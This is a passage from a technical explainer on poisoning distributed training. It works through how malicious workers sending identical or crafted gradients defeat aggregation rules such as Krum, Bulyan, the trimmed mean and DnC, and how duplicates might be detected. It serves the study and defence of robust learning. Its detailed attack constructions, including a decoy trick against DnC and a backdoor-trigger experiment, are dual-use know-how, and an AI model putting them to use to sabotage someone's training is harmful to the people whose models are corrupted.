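This loss of 1.5 does not depend on the size of the gradient, so it matters more as the gradient shrinks. Suppose that later in training the honest workers send −2, 1 and 4 in some coordinate, so their values are still 3 apart but average only 1. If the attacker sends −1, the negated average, the two middle values are −1 and 1, and the output is 0. If it sends −10, the server discards that value, but the two middle values are now −2 and 1, and the output is −0.5, which reverses the step.

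With 5 attackers among 25 workers and normally distributed noise, attackers who send very low values shift the trimmed mean by about 0.40 standard deviations, compared with 0.31 for the median. With 12 attackers, the server drops 24 of the 25 values, so the trimmed mean is the median.

Lowering an input never raises the median or the trimmed mean, so attackers who want to push a coordinate down lose nothing by sending an enormous negative number. When Baruch and colleagues introduced ALIE, they reasoned that the server would easily discard a value too far from the mean. The trimmed mean does discard such a value, but as the example shows, it also discards an honest one. ALIE's small shift is an advantage only against rules based on a value's distance from the others.

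The rule that Baruch and colleagues call "trimmed mean" in their experiments is one of these. It averages the n − 2f values closest to the median, as in the second stage of Bulyan. They treat the ordinary trimmed mean as a variant of the same defence, expect similar results from it, and do not test it separately. The difference matters, as the table below shows by giving the shift in the output, in standard deviations, when 10 of every 51 workers are attackers and the honest values are normally distributed. The figures are exact only for a very large number of workers.

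| Rule | Attackers shift by 1 standard deviation | Attackers send an enormous value |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.20 | No limit |
| Median | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Ordinary trimmed mean | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Average of the n − 2f values closest to the median | 0.50 | 0.19 |

The subtle attack does more than twice as much damage as the crude one against the rule that Baruch and colleagues tested, but less damage than the crude one against the ordinary trimmed mean. Under the tested rule, the attackers pull the median towards their own value, and the server then keeps the values around this shifted median. Those values include the attackers' copies and leave out many honest values on the far side.

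### A Little Is Enough on MNIST and CIFAR-10

In their 2019 preprint, Baruch and colleagues tested ALIE with 51 workers, who split the training data. They trained a small network with about 80,000 parameters on MNIST for 150 epochs (passes through the data), and a convolutional network with about a million parameters on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs. The server used the plain average, the average around the median just described, Krum, or Bulyan with Krum as its inner rule. In their training algorithm, the server measures accuracy on the test images after each round and returns the most accurate model from the run. This probably makes the attack look weaker than it was, since a model whose accuracy rose and then fell would still be judged by its best round.

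On MNIST, 12 of the 51 workers (24%) shifted every parameter by 1.5 standard deviations. All four rules lost accuracy. Krum lost the most, followed by Bulyan, the average around the median, and the plain average.

On CIFAR-10, 20% of the workers shifted every parameter by one standard deviation, and the order was the same. Baruch and colleagues report each loss as a percentage of the accuracy without an attack, which was 59.6%. The losses cannot be percentage points, because a loss of 66 points would leave a negative accuracy. The last column converts them.

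| Rule | Reported drop | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 43% |
| Average around the median | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

Why did the server do best with no defence at all? Baruch and colleagues explain it by dilution, since the plain average mixes the attackers' vectors with those of all the honest workers. The other three rules discard vectors or values, and when most of what they discard is honest, the attackers' share of the result goes up. In Bulyan on MNIST, for example, the attackers' share rises from 24% to 44% if all 12 malicious vectors survive the first stage. (Baruch and colleagues give 48%.)

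We can check this explanation against their earlier test, in which all the workers shifted their parameters and the server took the plain average. In that test, the model reached 28.4% on CIFAR-10 with a shift of half a standard deviation and 20.9% with a shift of one. The 20% with Krum is almost the same as the 20.9% for a full shift, as expected if Krum returned the attackers' vector in nearly every round. The 33% with the average around the median is somewhat better than the 28.4% for half a standard deviation, the shift that the normal calculation gives for that rule. With only 51 workers, the shift should be slightly smaller, because the attackers' value is close to the edge of the range that the server keeps and falls outside it in some coordinates. The 43% with the plain average is between the results for no shift and for half a standard deviation, and fits a shift of about 0.2.

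The MNIST result is harder to explain in this way. At 1.5 standard deviations, the attackers' value is so far from the median that the server should usually discard most of the copies. By this calculation, the average around the median should then shift about as much as the plain average, or less, yet it lost more accuracy. This may be partly because real gradients are not exactly normal.

Baruch and colleagues also varied the number of attackers on CIFAR-10, up to 25% of the workers, keeping the shift at one standard deviation. The damage grew with the number of attackers for every rule. With Krum, attackers making up 5% of the workers, or two or three of the 51, reduced accuracy by 33%. At 10%, every rule except the plain average lost a lot of accuracy.

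Dilution also protected the plain average against a backdoor, but only a weak one. In the test by Baruch and colleagues, the attackers wanted the model to assign any image with a bright square in its top left corner to class 0. With 12 attackers among 51 workers and the average around the median, the final model assigned every marked MNIST image and 81% of the marked CIFAR-10 images to class 0. With the plain average, the rates were 37% on MNIST and 7% on CIFAR-10, the latter no better than chance. When the attackers allowed themselves to deviate by a full standard deviation on MNIST instead of 0.2 and gave the backdoor more weight in training, it worked on 100% of marked images with the plain average too, and the model still classified 95.6% of ordinary images correctly.

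The plain average is still unsafe, because a single worker can set it to anything. Baruch and colleagues point out that attackers who do not know which rule the server uses could have one worker send a huge vector in case the server takes the plain average, and the rest send the ALIE vector in case it does not.

One NeurIPS reviewer of Baruch and colleagues' paper called the experiments "oversimplified", with a few models, small datasets and a single arrangement of workers. Another asked whether the paper had shown anything beyond defences failing when their assumptions don't hold. This reviewer thought the real finding was that honest gradients may vary too much for robust statistics to work, and that the paper should have analysed this further. That reading is consistent with the published abstract, which makes the attack conditional on high variance between the workers' gradients. It is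 also consistent with the calculations for the median and the trimmed mean, where every limit on the attackers' influence is a multiple of σ. If each worker used batches four times as large, σ would halve, and so would the distance the attackers could move the output.

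## Why does Krum select a gradient that several attackers repeat?

Krum compares whole vectors instead of separate coordinates and scores each one by its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. When all the attackers send the same vector u, the copies have zero distance between them, which lowers their scores.

Each copy has f − 1 others at distance zero, so only n − 2f − 1 of the neighbours counted in its score are honest. In the worst case that Krum allows, n − 2f = 3, a copy's score is the sum of two non-zero distances, while an honest vector's score is the sum of f + 1. With 25 workers, 11 of them Byzantine, a copy's score includes 2 non-zero distances and an honest vector's includes 12. The copies can therefore have the lowest score even when they are much farther from the honest vectors than the honest vectors are from each other.

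El Mhamdi and colleagues noticed in 2018 that identical vectors lower their own Krum scores, and used this in an attack on a single coordinate. A year later, Xie and colleagues used it to reverse the whole gradient.

### A one-dimensional example

Xie and colleagues give an example with nine workers and one parameter. Six honest workers send gradients of 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, which average about 0.217. Three attackers all send −0.1. Krum computes each gradient's score from its 9 − 3 − 2 = 4 nearest neighbours.

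| Value | Squared distances to the four nearest neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 (each copy) | 0 + 0 + 0.0100 + 0.0144 | 0.0244 |
| 0 | 0.0004 + 0.0100 + 0.0100 + 0.0100 | 0.0304 |
| 0.02 | 0.0004 + 0.0144 + 0.0144 + 0.0144 | 0.0436 |
| 0.14 | 0.0144 + 0.0144 + 0.0196 + 0.0576 | 0.1060 |
| 0.26 | 0.0144 + 0.0144 + 0.0576 + 0.0576 | 0.1440 |
| 0.38 | 0.0144 + 0.0144 + 0.0576 + 0.1296 | 0.2160 |
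| 0.5 | 0.0144 + 0.0576 + 0.1296 + 0.2304 | 0.4320 |

Krum returns −0.1, and the server steps uphill.

Krum selects −0.1 here only because the attackers repeat it. If one attacker sent −0.1 and the other two sent values too far away to affect the choice, the four nearest neighbours of −0.1 would all be honest, and its score would be 0.2116. Krum would then return 0.02, which has a lower score of 0.0868.

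The attackers can choose any shared value between −0.22 and −0.04, and Krum will return it. If the value is below −0.22, the copies are too far from their two honest neighbours, and Krum returns 0.14. If it is between −0.04 and 0, the copies are so close to the honest 0 that they lower its score below their own, and Krum returns 0. This still suits the attackers fairly well, because a gradient of 0 leaves the model unchanged.

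The example also depends on how many neighbours each score counts. With one more neighbour, as in some later analyses of Krum, each copy scores 0.082 and the honest gradient 0 scores 0.05, so the server would return 0. *Source code for fedlib.aggregators.multikrum*, from Blades, a public library for testing robust federated learning, uses the original n − f − 2 neighbours.

### The theorem

Theorem 2 of Xie and colleagues gives conditions under which Krum always selects the copies. It assumes the worst case, n − 2f = 3, and honest gradients that all have the same expectation g. The attackers send u = −εv̄. The other premises are:

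1. Every honest gradient is within ‖v̄‖ of the honest average v̄.
2. Any two honest gradients are at least some distance β > 0 apart.
3. The attackers choose ε small enough that ε‖v̄‖ ≤ β.
4. There are enough honest workers: h > 2(ε + 2)²/ε² + 2.

The proof compares the largest score a copy can have with the smallest score an honest gradient can have. The distance from u to v̄ is (1 + ε)‖v̄‖, so by premise 1 every honest gradient is within (2 + ε)‖v̄‖ of u. A copy has two honest neighbours, so its score is at most 2(2 + ε)²‖v̄‖².

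An honest vector has h − 2 neighbours. Its honest neighbours are at least β away, which is at least ε‖v̄‖ by premise 3, and the copies are also at least ε‖v̄‖ away, because (1 + ε)‖v̄‖ − ‖v̄‖ = ε‖v̄‖. An honest score is therefore at least (h − 2)ε²‖v̄‖². By premise 4, this exceeds a copy's maximum score, so Krum returns −εv̄. The expected output is −εg, so the expected descent step goes directly uphill.

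The fourth premise requires more than 20 honest workers for ε = 1, more than 52 for ε = 0.5 and more than 884 for ε = 0.1. A small ε is easier to use than it appears from these numbers. They grow as ε shrinks because the proof counts a distance of only ε‖v̄‖ for each honest neighbour, although the real distances between honest gradients do not shrink when the attackers choose a smaller ε.

The theorem also cannot apply to a model with one or two parameters, because its premises then conflict. Premise 1 confines the honest gradients to a ball of radius ‖v̄‖, while premises 2 and 3 keep them at least ε‖v̄‖ apart. In d dimensions, such a ball holds at most (1 + 2/ε)ᵈ gradients spaced that far apart. Since (ε + 2)²/ε² equals (1 + 2/ε)², premise 4 requires more than twice as many as fit in two dimensions.

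With more parameters, it can apply, but rarely to a group as small as the 14 honest workers in Xie and colleagues' experiments. With h = 14, premise 4 requires ε to be above 1.38, while the other premises limit it to about 1.47 in any number of dimensions. None of the factors Xie and colleagues tested is in this range.

The conclusion about the expected output also requires the premises to hold in every round with the same ε. If the noise is normally distributed, two honest gradients will occasionally be closer together than any fixed ε allows. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that premise 1 cannot always hold, and they describe their conditions as sufficient but not necessary. Krum still fails in their example, which violates premises 1, 3 and 4.

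### Why the attack works with fewer workers

A rougher calculation explains the attack better for models with many parameters. Let R be the typical distance between an honest gradient and v̄, and let L = (1 + ε)‖v̄‖ be the distance between u and v̄. If the noise is spread over many coordinates, the errors of two honest workers are nearly perpendicular to each other and to v̄. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between two honest gradients is then about 2R², and the squared distance from u to an honest gradient is about R² + L².

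When n − 2f = 3, a copy scores about 2(R² + L²). If u is farther from the honest gradients than they are from each other, an honest vector scores about (f + 1) · 2R². The copy has the lower score when

L < √f · R.

With 11 attackers, u can be up to 3.3 times as far from v̄ as a typical honest gradient. El Mhamdi and colleagues did essentially this calculation for their own attack and also found that the limit grows with √f. For the medoid, which uses plain distances instead of squared ones, they found that the limit grows with f itself.

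For other numbers of attackers, the same reasoning gives

L < R · √((n − 3)/(n − 2f − 1)).

With 25 workers, the limit falls from 3.3R for 11 attackers to 1.25R for 5 and R for one. A lone attacker can succeed without copies because a vector near the honest average has little noise of its own, so it is closer to the honest gradients than they are to each other. Repetition extends this advantage to vectors farther from the average. The formula also fits the results of Baruch and colleagues, who found that two or three ALIE attackers among 51 workers were enough to hurt Krum, since a shift of one standard deviation is just inside the limit.

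These limits are approximate. If most of the noise is in a few directions, some honest gradients will be unusually close to the others and have lower scores than the formula assumes.

The attack tends to get easier as training proceeds, because ‖v̄‖ shrinks relative to R. The guarantee Blanchard and colleagues proved for Krum stops applying much earlier, because with 11 attackers among 25 workers it requires the gradient to be about 59 times as long as an honest worker's typical error.

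### Krum on CIFAR-10

Xie and colleagues tested Krum with the same network, batch size and warm-up as in their test of the median. In each round, they replaced 11 of the 25 gradients with −εv̄, where v̄ was the average of the other 14. The table compares their results with the output the plain average would have given, the theorem's requirement, and the noise level at which the rough formula predicts that Krum will select the copies.

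| ε | Plain average | Honest workers the theorem requires | Noise R required by the rough formula | Result with Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52v̄ | More than 884 | 0.33‖v̄‖ | Training failed |
| 0.5 | 0.34v̄ | More than 52 | 0.45‖v̄‖ | Training failed |
| 1 | 0.12v̄ | More than 20 | 0.60‖v̄‖ | Training failed |
| 10 | −3.84v̄ | Does not apply | 3.3‖v̄‖ | Training continued |

The theorem covers none of these cases, so the experiment is evidence that the attack works but does not test the theorem. The rough formula fits the results if the noise was at least 0.6 but less than 3.3 times as long as the honest average. Xie and colleagues did not report the noise level or test any factor between 1 and 10, so the experiment does not show where Krum begins to withstand the attack.

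In all three cases where Krum failed, plain averaging would still have moved the model in the right direction, though more slowly, whereas Krum moved it in the opposite direction.

The smallest factor ε does not necessarily do the most damage, because a shorter vector is easier to get selected but must be selected in more rounds to reverse the average step. If Krum selects the copies in a fraction p of rounds and otherwise returns an honest gradient, the average step is roughly (1 − p − pε)v̄. This points against v̄ only if p is more than 1/(1 + ε), which is 91% for ε = 0.1 but 50% for ε = 1.

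### Why the earlier test missed the failure

In *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues tested Krum with a long opposite vector, like −εv̄ with a large ε. In the one-dimensional example, the three attackers send about −2.17 when ε = 10. The copies are still at distance zero from each other, but each copy's two honest neighbours add 4.69 and 4.78 to its score, for a total of 9.48. Krum therefore returns the honest gradient 0.14, whose score is 0.106.

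A long vector is a sensible way to show that the plain average needs replacing, because with 11 attackers among 25 workers, the average changes direction only if ε is more than 14/11, or about 1.27. But Krum easily rejects the attack that damages the average most, so surviving that attack is little evidence of how Krum performs against the attacks it handles worst.

### Multi-Krum

According to *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning* (2019), Krum can take up to n times as many steps as plain averaging when all the workers are honest. Multi-Krum avoids much of this slowdown by averaging the m best-scoring vectors.

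In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) measured the difference on medical data held by six institutions or regions. Without attackers, a model that classified skin lesions reached a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over the classes) of 49.6% with the plain average, 48.0% with Multi-Krum and 23.2% with Krum. Malkani also tested attacks, including Fall of Empires with ε = 0.5. But with six participants, Krum and Multi-Krum tolerate only one attacker, so the results don't show how they handle a vector that several attackers repeat.

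Multi-Krum averages the m gradients with the lowest scores. Identical vectors have identical scores, so if one copy of u has the lowest score, all f copies fill the first f places. Multi-Krum then returns exactly u when m is f or less, just as Krum does. When m is larger, the average also includes some honest gradients, which dilute the copies.

A common choice, which Malkani takes from the original experiments, is m = n − f. In the one-dimensional example, this means that the server averages the six lowest-scoring values:

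(−0.1 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0 + 0.02 + 0.14)/6 ≈ −0.023.

The output still has the wrong sign, while the plain average of all nine values is 0.11. Three of the six selected values are copies, and the other three are the honest values closest to them. The server discarded 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, which would have corrected the sign.

With 11 attackers among 25 workers, copies can fill 11 of Multi-Krum's 14 places, or 79%, compared with 44% of the plain average. If the three remaining honest gradients average v̄, the output is (3 − 11ε)v̄/14. The coefficient of v̄ is slightly positive for ε = 0.1, but negative for any ε above 0.27. With 5 attackers, the copies fill 5 of 20 places and the output is (15 − 5ε)v̄/20, whose coefficient is negative only if ε is above 3. Multi-Krum with m = n − f is therefore much safer than Krum when there are few attackers, but not when nearly half the workers are attackers.

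Heterogeneity could make it easier for copies to enter the average. Multi-Krum with m = n − f excludes the f vectors with the highest scores, which may come from honest workers with unusual data. In Malkani's runs without attackers, Multi-Krum gave one of the six skin-lesion centres no influence. When the largest centre attacked and Multi-Krum rejected its update, the server had to include the centre it normally left out, and accuracy was two points higher than in a control run without the attacker.

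### Bulyan

Bulyan's first stage selects n − 2f vectors, usually by running Krum repeatedly, and copies of the attackers' gradient can also make up much of this set.

Copying helps less with each round of selection. When the server removes a copy, each remaining copy loses one neighbour at distance zero, and every vector's score counts one fewer neighbour. A copy still has n − 2f − 1 honest neighbours, so its score stays the same, while the honest scores fall. The last copy gets no advantage from repetition, but if u is closer to v̄ than a typical honest gradient is (L < R in the rough formula), Krum will still select it before any honest vector, and all f copies will enter the selected set.

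Bulyan's second stage averages the values closest to the median in each coordinate, which may then amplify the copies. With n = 4f + 3, the fewest workers that Bulyan allows, the selected set contains 2f + 3 vectors, and the server keeps only three values in each coordinate. If there are at least three copies, and at least two selected honest values lie on each side of u in a coordinate, the median is u and all three values closest to it are copies, so the output in that coordinate is exactly u.

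For example, suppose three of 15 workers are attackers, and each sends −0.1 in some coordinate. Bulyan selects nine vectors. If these are the three attackers' vectors and six honest ones with the values −0.3, −0.2, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the median is −0.1, and the server averages the three copies of −0.1. The selected honest values average about 0.07, so the attackers, who are a fifth of the workers, have reversed the sign of the result.

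This result is compatible with El Mhamdi and colleagues' theorem about Bulyan, which limits how far each coordinate of the output can be from the honest workers' values, in proportion to the noise. In the example, −0.1 is well within the honest range. The theorem does not guarantee that the output has the right sign.

Their experiments with identical vectors could not reveal this problem, because the attackers altered only one coordinate. All the attackers sent v̄ with that coordinate increased as much as possible without the aggregation rule rejecting the vector. With 18 attackers among 39 workers on CIFAR-10, the attack reduced Krum's accuracy by 33% and prevented the medoid from producing a useful model. On MNIST, with 27 attackers among 57 workers, both rules failed to recover for at least 950 epochs after a 50-epoch attack.

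El Mhamdi and colleagues then tested Bulyan with 9 attackers among 39 workers, the most it allows. The attack had no visible effect on either dataset. On MNIST, Krum and the medoid still failed at a learning rate of 1, but at 0.2 they withstood the attack and only trained more slowly. Bulyan resisted the attack because its second stage discards values far from the median in each coordinate. A short −εv̄ usually contains no such values, since it can lie within the honest range in almost every coordinate.

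Xie and colleagues suspected that Bulyan might share Krum's flaw, because it is built on Krum, but they did not test this. Measurements by Baruch and colleagues support the suspicion. They found heavy losses for Bulyan under ALIE, another attack that stays close to the honest values in every coordinate.

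## Is sending the same gradient the attackers' best choice?

Sending the same gradient is as good as any other choice when the server uses the plain average, the median, the trimmed mean or the geometric median, because f copies of one vector can produce any output that f different malicious vectors can produce in the same round. Against Krum, copying is the easiest way to get a distant vector selected. But different vectors do better against some rules that use the variance of the vectors the server receives, and the attackers still have to decide which vector to copy.

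### Rules for which copies are enough

For the plain average, only the sum of the malicious vectors matters, so the attackers can replace any f vectors with f copies of their mean.

With the median or the trimmed mean, attackers who send different vectors could also get the same output by all sending one vector. In each coordinate, the output never falls when an input rises. Suppose the attackers' values in some coordinate range from a to b. The output is then at least what it would be if they all sent a, and at most what it would be if they all sent b. The output changes continuously as a shared value moves from a to b, so some shared value gives the same output as the different ones. Choosing such a value in every coordinate gives the single vector. For example, if three honest workers send −1, 2 and 5 and two attackers send 0 and 9, the median is 2, and it is also 2 if both attackers send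 2.

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) state in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* that attackers can push a coordinate as far as possible in one direction, against both rules, by sending any f values, equal or not, beyond the most extreme honest one.

The geometric median behaves as if each vector pulled the output towards itself with a force of 1, whatever its distance. The f attackers exert a combined pull of at most f, which they reach only when they all pull in the same direction. Suppose that f different vectors make some point y the geometric median. The pulls balance at y, so the honest workers' combined pull there is at most f. If the attackers all send y instead, any step away from y increases the distance to each of the f copies by the length of the step, and reduces the total distance to the honest vectors by at most f times that length. The output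 therefore stays at y.

In the earlier example with honest vectors (1, 2), (3, 2) and (2, 3), an attacker moved the geometric median to (2, 2) by sending (2, −98). Sending (2, 2) would have had the same effect.

### Krum

At least n − 2f − 1 of the neighbours counted in a malicious vector's Krum score are honest, so the score cannot be lower than the sum of the vector's squared distances to the nearest n − 2f − 1 honest vectors. The score reaches this minimum when the other attackers send copies of the vector, because each copy is at distance zero. Fang and colleagues describe the other attackers' vectors as "support" for the chosen one, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, keep all the malicious vectors the same for this reason.

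This does not quite prove that copies are optimal, because copies of u can also lower the scores of honest vectors. They cannot do so if u is farther from each honest vector than that vector's h − 2 nearest honest neighbours are. In that case, if Krum rejects u when the attackers send f copies of it, no other choice of supporting vectors will get u selected.

In the one-dimensional example with nine workers, Krum returned the three attackers' shared value if it was between −0.22 and −0.04. Whatever the attackers send, they cannot get Krum to select a value below −0.22, because that value would score more than 0.106 and the honest 0.14 never does. But if all three attackers send −0.02, Krum returns the honest 0. If one sends −0.02 and the other two send −0.04, the scores are 0.0028 for −0.02, 0.0040 for the honest 0 and 0.0056 for −0.04, so Krum returns −0.02. Sending different vectors can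 therefore produce some outputs close to the honest ones that sending identical vectors cannot. This is rarely useful to attackers who could have pushed the output to almost −0.22.

### When different vectors do better

The argument for the median doesn't apply to the mean around the median, because lowering a malicious value can raise the output if the server then excludes that value. Sending identical gradients may still work well against this rule, as ALIE did.

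Copies are easier to detect if the server checks the covariance of the vectors it receives, which measures how much they vary in each direction. If all f attackers send the same vector at distance L from v̄, they add (fh/n²)L² to the variance in a single direction, which is 0.16L² with 25 workers, 5 of them Byzantine. If the honest noise is spread over many coordinates and has typical length R, it adds only about 0.04R² in any one direction. The copies therefore stand out once L is more than about half of R, whereas Krum would accept them up to about 1.25R.

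Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's divide-and-conquer (DnC) defence uses this. On a random sample of the coordinates, the server subtracts the mean of the received vectors and finds the direction in which they vary most. It scores each vector by its squared distance from the mean along that direction, removes the f highest-scoring vectors (in the standard setting) and averages the rest.

Two attackers can defeat this filter by sending different vectors. Suppose the server uses both coordinates and six honest workers send (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 0) and (0, 0), so v̄ is zero.

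- If both attackers send (4, 0), the direction of greatest variance is horizontal. The attackers are 3 from the mean along it and no honest vector is more than 2 away. The server removes both copies and returns (0, 0). Wherever the attackers place two copies, they cannot move the output by more than about 0.7.
- If one attacker sends (100, 0) and the other sends (0, 10), the direction of greatest variance is still almost horizontal, because the first attacker dominates it. Along that direction, the first attacker is 87.5 from the mean, the honest (−1, 0) is about 13.5 away and the second attacker is about 12.6 away. The server removes the first two and keeps (0, 10). The output is about (0.17, 1.67).

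The first attacker is a decoy. The larger its vector, the larger the second attacker's can be, and there is no limit to how far the two can move the output. A server that recalculated the direction after each removal would catch the second attacker.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested DnC against an attack designed for it, which reduced accuracy by 6.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, a convolutional network. But all the attackers sent the same vector, and the server made only one pass, so the test is weak evidence of how well DnC would work against a decoy.

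Attackers also have a reason to spread out if the server gives less weight to workers whose gradients are unusually similar.

### A value that the server keeps selecting

Looking at covariance does not always make copies a bad choice. Smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA) considers every set of n − f received vectors, measures the variance of each set in the direction where it is greatest, and averages the set for which this number is smallest. If a set contains all f attackers, its variance in any direction has two parts: the variance it would have if they all sent their mean, and an additional part from the differences between them. Replacing different vectors with copies of their mean removes the second part without changing the set's average. (This is not a proof that copies are optimal against SMEA, because the replacement also changes the variance of other sets.)

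Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, use identical gradients to attack SMEA. They study stability, meaning how little the trained model changes when one training example of an honest worker changes. In a simple version of their construction, there is one parameter and 15 workers, 5 of them Byzantine. Five honest workers send 1 and five send −1, so the honest average is 0 and the variance is 1. The five attackers all send 2. Together, the five 1s and five 2s have a variance of only 0.25, so SMEA selects them and returns their average, 1.5.

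The attackers can exclude all the −1s in this way only if they make up at least a third of the workers. The value 2 comes from a formula in the proof, but the attackers could send any value below 3, where the variance of their set reaches 1. A value just below 3 would raise the output to almost 2.

In their experiment, Boudou and colleagues searched for this limit numerically. The attackers observe one honest worker's first gradient. If it is negative, they all send the largest value that SMEA will still select, minus a margin of 0.001. Otherwise, they all send the smallest such value, plus 0.001. Changing a single training example can therefore reverse the direction in which the attackers push the model.

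Boudou and colleagues ran this attack with 15 workers for five rounds, varying the number of attackers from 1 to 7. In every case, it caused a larger generalisation error (the gap between a model's loss on its training data and on new data) than the worst attack available to workers who can only corrupt their own data. They chose the honest data to suit the attack and did not try different malicious values, so the result shows that identical gradients can do a lot of damage to SMEA, but not that they are the attackers' best choice.

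### Which vector should the attackers copy?

Fang and colleagues treat the choice as an optimisation problem that the attackers solve in every round. Let w be the model the server would have produced without the attack and w′ the model it produces with it. Let s list the direction in which each parameter would have changed without the attack, +1 for up and −1 for down. The attackers maximise

sᵀ(w − w′),

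the total distance by which they push the parameters back against those directions. Fang and colleagues call this the directed deviation goal.

Against Krum, Fang and colleagues simplify the problem by assuming that all the attackers send the same model, x − λs, where x is the current model. This is equivalent to sending a negated gradient whose entries all have the same size. The attackers set λ to an upper bound and halve it until Krum selects their model. They then replace the other f − 1 copies with random vectors very close to the first, since exact copies would be easy to detect. Against the median and the trimmed mean, the attackers draw separate values just above the largest or just below the smallest honest values.

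They tested these attacks with 100 workers, 20 of them malicious. The table gives the error rate of a neural network on MNIST. Attackers with partial knowledge see only the data and models of the 20 malicious workers.

| Rule | No attack | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Median | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

The direction of the push mattered a great deal against the trimmed mean. In a test with logistic regression, a simpler model, Fang and colleagues also let the attackers maximise the distance between w and w′ in any direction. This attack left the trimmed mean's error at 0.10, slightly below the 0.12 without an attack, while the directed attack raised it to 0.52. Both kinds of attack worked against Krum. The best attack also depends on the rule, as the vectors designed for the trimmed mean had no effect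 on Krum, whose error stayed at 0.14.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr always send copies, in the common form u = v̄ + ζa. They fix the direction a in advance and search for the most damaging ζ. The direction can be −v̄ scaled to length 1, −σ as in ALIE, or −1 times the sign of each coordinate of v̄. If the attackers know the server's rule, they can tailor ζ to it, for example by finding the largest ζ at which Krum still selects u. If they don't know the rule, they can use one of two general limits:

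- **Min-Max:** the distance from u to the farthest honest gradient must be no more than the largest distance between two honest gradients.
- **Min-Sum:** the sum of squared distances from u to the honest gradients must be no more than the largest such sum for any honest gradient.

The Min-Sum limit only requires u to be no farther from v̄ than the farthest honest gradient is, because the sum of any vector u's squared distances to the honest gradients equals h‖u − v̄‖² plus a constant that doesn't depend on u.

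For the three honest gradients used earlier, (3, 1), (4, −1) and (5, 3), with a = −σ = (−1, −2), Min-Max allows ζ up to about 0.84, which gives u ≈ (3.16, −0.69). Min-Sum allows ζ up to 1, which gives (3, −1), the same vector as ALIE with z = 1. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe Min-Sum as the stricter limit, but their published formula makes it the looser one here. Using the smallest honest sum instead of the largest would make it stricter, limiting ζ to about 0.45.

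The next table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, 50 workers and 10 attackers who saw all the honest gradients. The last five columns show the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack (%) | ALIE | Min-Max | Min-Sum | Fang and colleagues | Tailored ζ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5 | 9.9 | 17.4 | 30.1 | 21.8 | 43.6 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6 | 20.5 | 27.8 | 30.8 | 12.6 | 36.8 |
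| Bulyan | 66.9 | 33.8 | 35.5 | 44.5 | 12.3 | 45.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7 | 22.8 | 41.6 | 33.5 | 15.8 | 45.8 |
| Median | 65.5 | 20.7 | 34.7 | 39.6 | 12.9 | 40.9 |

Across all their experiments, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr claim that their attacks do 1.5 to 60 times as much damage as earlier ones. The largest ratios can be misleading because they occur where an earlier attack had almost no effect. On a dataset of shopping records, for example, the attack of Fang and colleagues reduced accuracy under median aggregation by 0.2 points, while the tailored attack reduced it by 11.0.

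The fixed formula sometimes won. On MNIST with Bulyan, ALIE cost 9.2 points, more than Min-Max (4.8), Min-Sum (8.2) or the tailored attack (7.5).

Much of the advantage over ALIE on CIFAR-10 may come from a larger shift. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr chose a = −σ for that dataset when the attackers didn't know the rule, so Min-Max and Min-Sum were the same attack as ALIE with a different z. For 50 workers and 10 attackers, the formula in Baruch and colleagues' preprint gives a z of about 0.47, less than half the value they used in their experiments. The Min-Sum limit as printed allows a z of about 1 or more, because the farthest honest gradient is at least as far from v̄ as a typical one.

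Staying close to the honest gradients can also weaken an attack. *FedReview* (2024), which proposes a defence, reports tests in which Min-Max and Min-Sum were ineffective in practical federated learning even when the server had no defence. It attributes this to the distance limits, which keep the attack factor too small.

The results for the trimmed mean show another difficulty with calling any attack the best. With full knowledge, the attack of Fang and colleagues is optimal for their objective in each round, yet it caused a drop of 15.8 points, while copies with a tailored ζ caused a drop of 45.8. The largest push against the current update evidently does not do the most harm over a whole training run. One possible reason is that −σ pushes every parameter in the same direction in every round, so the shifts add up, while the directions in s can change from round to round. *PoisonedFL* (2024)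 similarly criticizes ALIE, Min-Max, Min-Sum and the attack of Fang and colleagues for coordinating the attackers' vectors within each round but neglecting consistency between rounds.

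## Can a server detect repeated gradients?

Sending identical gradients helps attackers get a distant vector past Krum, but the server can look for the repetition. The simplest check is to search the n received vectors for exact duplicates.

### Exact duplicates

Honest workers that train on random batches almost never send the same vector. There are about 10¹⁷⁰ ways to choose 50 images from the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set, and two workers sampling from the full set would have to draw the same 50 to send the same vector. If several workers send exactly equal vectors, the server can therefore safely assume that at most one of them is honest.

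How the server should treat the group is less obvious. Discarding the whole group removes every attacker in Fall of Empires or ALIE. In a mimic attack, however, the group includes the honest worker whose gradient the attackers copied, and that worker's data would lose all influence. If each attacker copied a different honest worker, the server would discard f honest gradients.

Keeping one vector from each group is safer. This completely undoes a mimic attack, because the copied gradient then counts only once. In the other attacks, it leaves a single copy of u, which Krum may still select if u is close enough to the honest average.

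A check for repeated gradients would wrongly flag honest workers that send identical ones. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, remark that duplicates are easy to detect if workers compute gradients on all their data instead of random batches, because the gradient then depends only on the data and the current model. For the same reason, two honest workers with the same data would send identical gradients in every round. A server that counts missing gradients as zero would also create a duplicate whenever two workers failed to reply.

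Attackers can evade a check for identical gradients by changing one digit in each copy, much as Fang and colleagues' attack on Krum does. Practical detectors therefore look for gradients that are suspiciously similar.

### How similar are noisy copies?

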